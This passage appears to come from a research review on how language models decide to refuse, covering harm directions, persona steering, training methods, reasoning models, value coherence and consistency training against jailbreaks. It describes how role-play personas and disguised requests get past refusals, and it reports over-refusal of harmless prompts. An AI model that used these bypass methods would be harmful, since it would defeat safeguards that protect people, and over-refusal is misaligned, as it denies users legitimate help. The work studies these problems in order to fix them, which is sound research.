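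The researchers then strengthened the harm signal throughout each reply. This made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. A random change of the same size made it refuse about 13% of those harmful requests. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm. But they also found a noticeably stronger harm signal in English, so weaker detection in other languages could still explain part of the gap. The large effect of strengthening the signal is consistent with this.

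### How a persona can override a refusal

Role-play prompts often get past refusals, possibly because they change which character the model plays. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, looked for this effect inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They calculated a direction for a compliant persona by comparing each model's activations under instructions to be compliant with its activations under the opposite instructions.

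Strengthening this persona direction cut Llama's refusals of 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, but Zhong and Li classified only 42% of the replies as compliance and 56% as incoherent or only partly revealing. In Qwen, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. The persona and refusal directions were only weakly opposed (cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen), so the persona wasn't simply cancelling the refusal signal.

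Zhong and Li argue that the model still forms a refusal signal, but that late in processing the persona prevents this signal from affecting the reply. They cite as their strongest evidence a test in which removing the persona direction brought Llama's refusal rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%.

That result is less informative than it looks, because the researchers removed the persona direction at the same layer where they had added it, which mostly undid their own change. Removing it two layers later restored refusals to 85.9%, and four layers later to only 49.8%. The experiment's design also partly determined that the effect would appear late, because they added the persona after 20 of Llama's 32 layers, so it could not have changed how earlier layers processed the request.

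A better test strengthened the refusal direction instead. Strengthening it before the persona's layer left refusals at 2.6%, while strengthening it after that layer raised them to between 43% and 66%. A strong persona signal can therefore override an already formed refusal signal. It is still unclear whether an ordinary role-play prompt works the same way, since the prompt is present from the first layer and could affect how the model interprets the request.

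If it works this way, role-play would mask the disposition to refuse, as packing keeps a glass from breaking while leaving it fragile. But if the model refuses only when it is playing a cautious assistant, the tendency to refuse may be better described as a trait of that character.

### What different training methods build

The location and strength of a refusal signal also depend on training. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Plain fine-tuning taught the models to imitate example replies, a second method added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and preference training used pairs of better and worse replies.

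In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of 2,000 disguised harmful requests that got a harmful reply. The second is the share of 250 harmless but risky-looking prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
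| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| Preference training | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Plain fine-tuning on Llama reduced harmful replies by only 8 percentage points and increased refusals of harmless prompts by 54. We would expect this if the model had learned to refuse requests that look alarming, with little regard to whether they are harmful. Gemma with reasoning gave 20 points fewer harmful replies, with almost no over-refusal. Preference training reduced harmful replies the most, but each model it produced still refused about a third of the harmless prompts.

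The training method also affected the internal measurements. In all three models, plain fine-tuning and preference training produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal grew gradually across the layers after training with reasoning, but peaked in the middle or later layers after the other methods. A claim about where in a model refusal is decided may therefore hold for only one training method.

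The researchers wanted refusal to be spread across many components, to improve without loss of general ability, and to be correctable through small edits. No method achieved all three. The comparison is imperfect because preference training needed a different set of examples, so the method was not the only thing that varied. Another weakness is that the researchers used keyword matching to identify refusals of harmless prompts. Results also varied between two runs of one version of Gemma with the same settings, even though it always chose the most likely token. It refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in the first run but complied with them in the second.

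### Refusals before safety training

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average and 3% of harmless ones. Their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. In two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the chat version's refusal direction also controlled refusal in the base version. Safety training seems to have strengthened something that already existed in those two models.

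The pretraining data might explain this. Both models came out after ChatGPT, so their data may have included its refusals. Developers now also often filter pretraining data or add text written by other models. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, learned almost entirely from text collected before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and suppressing a single direction did not remove them. Steering it towards refusal often made it claim that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

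A follow-up check in the discussion below the post suggests another source of refusals. Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals were also claims of inability. A base model continues text, and polite assistants in the text it learned from may often decline harmful requests. Some refusals could therefore begin as predictions of what such a character would say, which would fit the later finding that a persona can override them.

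Reblitz-Richardson found less continuity in OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released versions from throughout its training. The directions that represent moral content were almost fully formed by the end of pretraining. The final refusal direction, however, had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the base model, about twice the chance benchmark of 0.07. Safety training seems to have built most of this model's refusal mechanism on top of an existing understanding of morality. It appears that training creates refusal in some models and strengthens it in others.

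### Whether the signal tracks harm or sentence form

A direction calculated from averages reflects every consistent difference between two groups of prompts. If the harmful prompts are mostly commands and the harmless ones mostly statements, the direction will partly represent grammar. It could then predict refusals well on a test set with the same imbalance, but its prediction could change when someone rewords a command as a statement on the same subject. The risk is greatest when the harmful and harmless prompts come from separate collections, as in Zhong and Li's work.

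*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gives some evidence that the form of a question affects the refusal signal. It used questions that test for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal signal was weaker for multiple-choice questions than for open questions that the model refused. In Qwen3 8B, the difference was in the same direction but close to zero, and there were few refusals to measure.

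Sentence form doesn't fully explain this effect, because picking a letter reveals much less than writing an explanation. Refused questions are also likely to have strong refusal signals, so comparing them with multiple-choice questions in general may exaggerate the effect. Still, researchers who use multiple-choice questions to study refusal could be measuring a mechanism that is barely active.

Closely matched pairs of prompts make it harder to explain a harm direction by sentence form alone. Reblitz-Richardson paired, for example, a request for help embezzling from an employer with a request for help keeping the employer's accounts honestly. Kompella and Mahajan also matched each malicious request with a similar benign one. The paired requests still contain different words, however. A stricter test would also turn every request into a statement and back, and check that the harm signal follows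 the content.

### Models that reason before they refuse

A model that answers immediately must choose between refusing and helping when it writes its first words, while a reasoning model could choose at any point in its reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. For each prompt, they generated five separate lines of reasoning and then five replies from each.

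In all four models, replies varied substantially less when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning. This would not have happened if the models had decided before they began to reason. With GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model would refuse. Some of the switches between refusing and complying that resampling produces in reasoning models probably come from differences in the reasoning, which the user may never see.

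In a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, the first sentence of reasoning sometimes determined whether the model complied. One prompt asked for instructions on identity theft. When the reasoning began by noting that someone was asking about this, the model's average compliance score over 15 tries was 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model began by trying to work out how someone might do it, the average was 0.98.

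The researchers describe such openings as very similar in meaning, but one treats the request as coming from another person, while the other takes on the task. The different outcomes might therefore be another effect of the role the model adopts. Either way, nothing in the request justified the difference. The example comes from prompts that the researchers chose because their outcomes varied widely between lines of reasoning, so it doesn't show how often a first sentence determines the outcome.

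In GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety rules, the decision to refuse or comply usually formed gradually. Reblitz-Richardson found that the model's reasoning could also change the outcome in either direction. The model refused all seven harmless requests tested when its reasoning began with an argument that the request was dangerous. It complied with six of ten harmful requests, and five of ten in a repeat, when its reasoning began with an argument that the request was acceptable.

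These samples are tiny, but they suggest that reasoning can affect refusal for better or worse. A model that reconsiders may notice harm it would otherwise have missed, or it may end up helping with a request it would otherwise have refused. Suppressing a single refusal direction was also less reliable in the four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested than in models that answer immediately, and it typically reduced scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. The 2024 account, in which one simple signal determines whether a model will refuse before it produces its first word, therefore describes reasoning models less well.

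### Whether a harm signal amounts to caring

A model can detect harm without wanting to avoid it, just as a poisoner needs to know which substances are toxic as much as a doctor does. A strong harm signal therefore doesn't establish that a model wants to avoid harm and that jailbreaks merely stop it from doing so.

Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harm signal hardly changed. The models still represented the requests as harmful but helped anyway. If a strong harm signal were enough to give a model a stable value, these models would have that value even though they had learned not to act on the signal.

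The case for a value is stronger if the harm signal normally causes refusal. Strengthening the signal did cause refusals in Zhao and colleagues' models and in Sarvam-30B, so it is more than a by-product of reading the request. In those models, a jailbreak that leaves the signal intact may be interrupting a real tendency to respond to harm. But the signal could still affect only whether the model refuses.

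To test how much of a model's moral understanding contributes to refusal, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3's activations between 42 pairs of matched requests and measured how far the model's moral judgement and refusal signals moved. Swapping the part that represents moral content produced 66% of the full swap's effect on moral judgement, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Swapping the harm direction alone produced 33% of the effect on refusal. OLMo-3's refusals seem to depend on a narrow harm signal and not on most of what the model uses to tell right from wrong.

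The gap between judgement and refusal could still be due to chance, since there were only 42 pairs. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of even the most harmful requests in a related test. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, moral content accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Suppressing refusal in Llama also lowered the accuracy of its moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while in OLMo-3 it made almost no difference. Llama's refusals therefore appear to depend on a broader moral assessment.

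Even that doesn't show that Llama cares about harm. Someone who cares about harm also warns people about dangers they haven't noticed, suggests safer ways to do things, and avoids causing damage when no one has asked for anything objectionable. A harm signal that affected all of these choices would be much better evidence of a value than one that affects only refusals.

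## Whether models keep the same preferences across contexts

If a model refuses harmful requests because it has a stable value, that value should also affect choices that don't involve refusing. For example, a model that declines to write fake reviews should pick an honest advertisement over a misleading one when someone asks which is better. Researchers look for such connections by giving models thousands of choices between two options and checking whether the answers are consistent with each other.

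### Inferring preferences from paired choices

Suppose a model has to choose, two at a time, between three ways for a town to spend a grant.

| Options | Coherent pattern | Incoherent pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic or library | Clinic | Clinic |
| Library or fountain | Library | Library |
| Clinic or fountain | Clinic | Fountain |

The first pattern fits a ranking with the clinic at the top and the fountain at the bottom. The second is what researchers call a cycle, in which every option loses to one of the others, so no ranking fits. A model that made each choice at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

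Models often choose differently when someone repeats the question, so researchers work with probabilities. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assume that an option's utility, meaning how much the model values it, varies randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation σ. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)],

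where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Fitting this formula to many choices gives a mean and a spread for every option.

If the clinic, library and fountain have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, the model chooses the clinic over the library 76% of the time and over the fountain 92% of the time. Although these means form a perfect ranking, choosing once between each pair would still produce a cycle about one time in ten.

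Researchers can infer a model's preferences from its choices when those preferences exist. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave an open model a known attitude to risk, then correctly estimated that attitude from choices the model had not seen in training. The paper also distinguishes making coherent choices about money and risk from being able to ignore economically irrelevant features of a choice.

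### The case for coherence

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between outcomes from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They usually asked each question ten times. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Utilities fitted to the choices also predicted new choices more accurately in larger models. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed very similar when the researchers translated the questions, added typos, relabelled the options or placed the questions inside long software logs.

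Swapping the order of two options sometimes changed the choice, although this was rarer in larger models. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever was listed first. But it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in either order. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is a learned way of expressing indifference, and they average over the two orders, which improved predictions of new choices.

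A simple bias towards "A" could produce the same results, because it would decide only choices where the preference was weak. Either way, the order effect in this example is a sign of a weak preference, and the model still had a clear preference when the amounts were further apart.

A model can have a low rate of cycles even if it ranks outcomes only coarsely. For example, a model might sort outcomes into five equal groups, from terrible to wonderful, always choosing the outcome from the better group and choosing at random within a group. A cycle can then occur only when all three outcomes come from the same group, which happens for about 4% of triples, and a quarter of those triples will be cycles. The total is about 1%, even though the model has no preferences within a group. The largest models were decisive in most comparisons, so their rankings were probably finer than this, but the cycle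 rate alone can't establish that.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models produced fewer cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). The correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67, and it was still −0.60 after the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured options in one position. For occupational tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. The link between capability and coherence is therefore well supported for questions but much less so for occupational tasks.

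This experiment is also evidence that harm affects models' preferences even when they aren't deciding whether to refuse. According to the fitted scores, a model would choose a question with a high risk of harm over an otherwise similar one with a low risk about a third of the time. The aversion to unwelcome truths was much stronger, with models choosing a question whose honest answer would probably displease the user only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues had filtered harmful questions out of the real ones they used, so the result on harm mostly concerns mild risks.

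### Making the same choice during another task

Mazeika and colleagues changed the wording and surroundings of their questions but kept the model's task the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether preferences stay the same when the task changes. They had five models choose between options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared these choices with the models' answers to the question on its own. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could reason briefly before each choice. They made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

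In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on four subjective traits, such as "vibes", and two factual ones, democracy and life expectancy. The researchers compared each model's choices on each trait between every pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons.

The researchers ran two further checks on Llama 3.3 70B, whose own figure was also 37%. Paraphrasing produced significant differences in 3 of 30 comparisons, and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 8 in 150, and at least 3 in 30 about a fifth of the time. So neither check gives clear evidence of an effect, while the effect of context is far too large to be due to chance.

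However, much of that effect may have little to do with values. Context changed the models' choices in 40% of comparisons on subjective traits, but also in 31% of those on factual ones. Whether people live longer in Peru or Kenya doesn't depend on who will read the answer, so a model that changes its answer is wrong in at least one context. The same process could explain many of the changes on subjective traits.

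The second experiment repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes, including sums of money, animal rescues, averted deaths and nuclear war. The rankings from different contexts were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. These results are compatible because the moves were small, averaging 2.5 places out of 50, and each outcome could move in any of ten pairs of contexts. In any single pair, about 22% of outcomes moved significantly.

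Small shifts in preferences can still matter. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions where that death might occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog script and for none in the other contexts. A safety test that used only the bare question would have missed this.

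Ratios between utilities varied more than rankings did. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio in the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Trhlik and colleagues treat this as evidence against fixed exchange rates, such as Mazeika and colleagues' estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the factor of 2.47 doesn't show how much that trade would change, because Mazeika and colleagues compare quantities of two goods with equal utility, while Trhlik and colleagues divide one utility by another. Their ratio can also become enormous when the second utility is close to zero.

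Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least. A model that ignored its task would look perfectly stable in this test, so Claude's sensitivity isn't necessarily a fault. An earlier study, *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), found a similar mix of broad agreement and local variation. Nearly all the models it tested most often chose options that reflected care and fairness, but their moral preferences were not robust.

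### Improving one option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, kept the task the same and varied the quality of one option. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making seven-step ladders. A ladder for the town's clinic might run from a barely staffed one to an excellent one. Models chose between each step and the same 30 competing outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers an adequate clinic to a library should also prefer an excellent clinic to the library. For each ladder and competing outcome, a model passed the test if it never chose a better version less often than the version one step below.

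Across 16 versions and settings of models, 59.5% of these sequences passed on average, ranging from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 without assistant training to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When the models compared two steps directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so they understood the ladders. Many failures were therefore real conflicts, in which a model preferred the excellent clinic to the adequate one but was less likely to choose the excellent clinic over the library than to choose the adequate clinic over the library.

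The test is strict in one way, because a single drop from ten choices out of 20 to nine is enough to fail. If each of the six steps up a ladder had the same independent chance of avoiding a drop, an overall pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of steps avoided one.

In another way, the test is lenient. A model that rejects every clinic, however good, passes because its results never fall. This may partly explain Opus 4.6's success, since its average results hardly changed from step to step. With reasoning on, only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any version tested. Rejecting every clinic in favour of a cure for Alzheimer's disease may be sensible, but it is no evidence that the model values better clinics more.

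The same leniency affects the finding that reasoning improves coherence. Reasoning raised the pass rate by 17 to 33 percentage points in three sizes of GPT-5.4, but it also reduced the share of sequences with a reliable trend in all three, so some of the gain may have come from flatter results. In GLM-4.5, reasoning lowered the pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%.

Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models are more coherent. GPT-5.4 mini passed more often than the full-sized GPT-5.4, and the small Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as the full-sized GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Three sizes from one family are weak evidence against a trend that Mazeika and colleagues found across 23 models. The two results can also both be right, because avoiding circular preferences among very different outcomes is easier than responding correctly to small improvements in one of them.

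### Short answers and long ones

In ordinary use, models write paragraphs rather than just pick a letter. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the values behind short and long answers from five families of small models. For the short answers, a model chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. Each action came with a list of values, like honesty or privacy, and Nair and Wang used a rating algorithm from online gaming to estimate which values the model tended to favour. For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments and put those for their preferred values first. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument.

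The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly. Training the models as assistants modestly improved the match. Long answers were more consistent with one another on everyday dilemmas than on contentious public issues such as crime and automation.

Nair and Wang compared ratings of 301 values, calculated from the models' choices in short answers and from the order of their arguments in long ones. They didn't compare the decisions themselves, so the weak correlation doesn't mean that the models usually reversed their decisions when they wrote more. A writer may open with the most persuasive argument even when another matters more to them, and GPT-4o may label arguments differently from the people who prepared the dilemmas. Either would weaken the correlation even if the models' preferences never changed. A better comparison would have the model decide the same dilemmas at both lengths and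 count the reversals.

Changing a model's role, like changing the length of the context, can affect how consistent its preferences are. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model whose moral choices changed with the presentation half as often after training. When the same model judged pairs of arguments, the rate of such changes rose from 29.9% to 38.5%.

### Whether models have values at all

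Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) begin *Do LLMs Have Values?* with evidence that seems to favour the sceptic. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji that belonged with each tweet, five times per tweet, at a low temperature of 0.2. The predictions were inconsistent for more than half of the tweets, while answers to maths problems hardly varied.

The inconsistency may only show indifference. Several emojis can suit a cheerful tweet, and choosing a heart one time and a smile the next doesn't conflict with any plausible value. A little variation is also enough to produce the result. If a model chose its most common emoji for each tweet 85% of the time, five predictions would all match for only about 44% of tweets. To test whether a model lacks values, a tester would need to give it choices where something of value is at stake.

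The researchers conclude that models have values, and they see individual answers as fluctuations around a stable centre. They put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models and compared the answers with survey responses from about 95,000 people. On ten dimensions, such as power, tradition and self-direction, the leading models clustered together, outside the range of the human national groups.

A stable centre is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an average over 150,000 answers will be steady even if each answer is largely random, just as the average of many rolls of a fair die is steady. Zhang and colleagues also report that many models vary less than any national group, but that compares one model's repeated answers with the differences between thousands of people. One person who took the survey many times would probably also vary less than a nation.

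The large differences between models and people are better evidence that training gives models lasting tendencies in how they answer questions about values. Those tendencies could still be limited to surveys. Someone can consistently rate honesty "very important" and still lie, so the survey results need support from evidence about choices with consequences.

### A changed value or changed circumstances

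A model can respond differently to new evidence about the user without any change in its values, as the example of the locked car showed. Suppose it weighs the harm from misuse 50 times as heavily as the benefit of helping, so it should help whenever the chance of misuse is below 2%. If it estimates that chance at 1% when the user mentions lost keys and 10% when the user mentions a neighbour's car, it would help in the first case and refuse in the second.

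The value would have changed if the weight fell from 50 to 5 when the user called the request fiction, while the estimated chance of misuse stayed the same. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) formalises this distinction for games. It uses one function for how much a player values each outcome and another for the expected value of each action. The expected value of cooperating can fall because the other player seems likely to cheat, even if the first player still wants the same outcomes.

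Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish a changed preference from a changed guess about what the user expects. This is a serious problem for the video blog context, where the model writes in the user's voice and may be choosing what that user would choose. Researchers could test this by stating in every context whose opinion the model should give and what facts it should assume. If the choices then agreed, the original differences probably came from the model's assumptions.

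A model might also have several sets of preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found, as its title indicates, that several hidden rankings predict models' choices better than one does. Mixing rankings can even create cycles that none of them contains. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

- clinic, library, fountain
- library, fountain, clinic
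- fountain, clinic, library

Suppose a model uses each of three rankings a third of the time: clinic, library, fountain; library, fountain, clinic; and fountain, clinic, library. It will choose the clinic over the library, the library over the fountain, and the fountain over the clinic, each two thirds of the time. If context affects which ranking the model uses, its choices could be consistent within each context and still conflict between contexts. This would fit Shanahan and colleagues' view of a chatbot as a range of characters.

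### Strong commitments and mild preferences

Strong preferences should be steadier than mild ones, for the same reason that clear refusals should be steadier than borderline ones. Trhlik and colleagues' results mostly fit this. Rank changed significantly in only 7% of comparisons for major world events, which included nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, compared with 24% for human life and 34% for animals.

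Human life is a serious concern, but many of the choices about it were close. A model may firmly prefer saving a life to receiving money and still have no firm view about whose life to save. The outcomes included averting one death in each of seven regions, and a model that valued lives equally wouldn't consistently rank one region above another. But it also wouldn't systematically favour different regions in different contexts, so the significant changes are still a worrying sign.

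Instructions can also override a model's usual choice. *Right vs. Right* (2024) tested models on conflicts between two worthwhile values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned its original choice 83.1% of the time when the prompt explicitly favoured the other value, but at most 44.1% of the time when the prompt only implied that preference through examples. How firmly models kept to their choices depended on which values were in conflict. Following a stated preference is often right when the decision belongs to someone else, so these figures don't mean that the same models would drop a refusal as easily.

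A consistent ranking may also have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94% of seven models' new choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as a competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who couldn't see the outcomes preferred work done for an outcome the model ranked high over work done for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognise it.

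Harmful outcomes did make a difference. When winning would fund something harmful, judges preferred the model's work to work with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Some models refused the task, and Zhou and Ackerman excluded those replies, so 40.5% understates the effect. They deliberately chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

The contrast suggests that models act on an aversion to harm more readily than on a ranking of acceptable outcomes. But most of the low-ranked outcomes in the main test still saved lives, so a model had no strong reason to do worse work for them. Milder preferences may also affect effort. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models kept working on a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it.

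## Training and evaluating for consistent behaviour

Developers can train a model to be more consistent, but they first have to decide which changes in a request should affect its decision. For example, a spelling mistake or an added "please" shouldn't change the answer to "How do I turn off a smoke alarm?", but adding "so that nobody in the house wakes up" should.

A model behaves consistently if it keeps its decision when only irrelevant details change, and changes it when a change in the facts makes a different decision right. Without the second condition, a model that always refuses or never refuses would count as perfectly consistent.

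Because replies vary by chance, the first condition is easiest to state in terms of probability. A model should be nearly as likely to refuse one version of a request as another that differs only in irrelevant ways. Even then, the replies can differ. If the model refuses each version 70% of the time, it will refuse one and answer the other 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Such disagreements are rare only when the probability of refusal is close to 0 or 1. This is reasonable to require for clear cases but debatable for close calls. Either answer to a close call may be defensible, but two users who send the same message could fairly expect the same treatment.

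### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its general-access models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. Anthropic wants Claude, like an actor, to adapt its tone and even its persona to the setting while keeping the same underlying values. It also asks Claude to resist attempts to dislodge those values through role-play, hypotheticals or persistent pressure, and to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

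Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best policy for the whole group. The group is the same whenever the message and context are the same, so this method should lead to the same decision each time, even though Claude can't remember its earlier decisions.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

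In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old one. By his summary, the new guidance is that a model should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of the current request. OpenAI also wants models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise.

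The two companies could disagree about which facts are relevant. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command that runs from the company through developers to users, and not to pursue the good of humanity independently. By that standard, a new instruction from a developer is a relevant fact, and a model that changes its refusal in response may be consistent.

Neither company claims that its models fully behave this way. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes a similar admission from OpenAI about its deployed models. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. If he is right, those examples help least with borderline requests, where refusals flip most often.

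### Training a model to copy its own plain reply

Consistency training means training a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the plain version. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two forms of it. The first, which other researchers had developed to reduce sycophancy, works on the model's output:

1. Take a plain harmful request that the model refuses.
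2. Disguise it, for example with a role-play story or by burying it in a long list of harmless requests.
3. Have the model reply to both versions, and keep the pair only if it refuses the plain version and answers the disguised one.
4. Train the model to give its reply to the plain version when it reads the disguised version.

If *y* is the reply to the plain request, training reduces

loss = −Σ log *P*(*y*ₜ | disguised request, earlier tokens of *y*),

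where the sum runs over the tokens of *y*. Suppose the plain reply begins with "Sorry". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.05 after the disguised request, the word adds about 3.0 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.95 cuts this to about 0.05.

Irpan and colleagues generate fresh training replies from the current model, so nobody has to write the refusals by hand. The examples therefore follow the rules the model has most recently learned, whereas a stored set of answers would still reflect the old rules after a developer changed them.

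The second form works on activations, the numbers inside the model, and ignores the reply. The model reads the disguised request, and training moves its activations towards those that the original model had when reading the plain one:

loss = average of ‖*h*(disguised) − *h*₀(plain)‖²,

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer and token, *h*₀ is the same list in the original model, and the average covers all layers and the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. If a token had only two activations, (2, 1) for the plain request and (5, 5) for the disguised one, the squared distance would be 9 + 16 = 25.

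Before trying this, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching the activations would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised the figure only to 65%, so the suggestion evidently affected the answer through many layers.

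### What each method cost Gemini

The researchers trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with both methods, with its reasoning switched off. They used two test sets to measure how often it helped with disguised harmful requests, and two others to measure how often it answered harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For comparison, they also tested a third method, which was to train Gemini 2.5 Flash on refusals written by an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

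| Training | Harmful help, ClearHarm | Harmful help, WildGuardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Output | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Averaged over the two harmless sets, the untrained model answered 93.8% of prompts, the activation-trained model 88.3% and the output-trained model 75.5%. Output training stopped nearly all the harmful replies, but it also quadrupled the share of harmless prompts that went unanswered, from about 6% to about 24%. Activation training raised that share only to about 12%, but it stopped far fewer harmful replies. Combining the two methods gave almost the same result as output training alone.

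The harmless sets are small, with 86 and 105 prompts, so activation training's loss of five or six points could be due to chance. The fall from 98.1% to 73.1% on WildJailbreak is too large to be explained that way. The refusal counts are still approximate because a language model judged the replies. When the researchers checked a deliberately difficult sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the model's verdicts on harmful replies but only 79% of those on refusals of harmless prompts.

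One likely cause of the extra refusals is the selection of training pairs. Every disguised request in the training set had a refusal as its target, so a model could do well by learning to refuse anything in an elaborate disguise, harmful or not, which would replace one shallow feature with another. The results partly fit this explanation, since WildJailbreak's harmless prompts imitate the style of jailbreaks, and output training lowered the score there by 25 points, compared with 12 on XSTest. But the older model's refusals lowered the WildJailbreak score by only 11 points, so the selection of pairs can't be the only cause.

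The usual remedy for over-refusal is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers, to the training data. Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that including them would fix the over-refusal. They also note that milder training settings led to fewer refusals but some loss of safety. The increase in over-refusal also varies by model. In Gemma 3 27B, output training cut harmful help on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the average share of harmless prompts answered fell only from about 95% to 91%.

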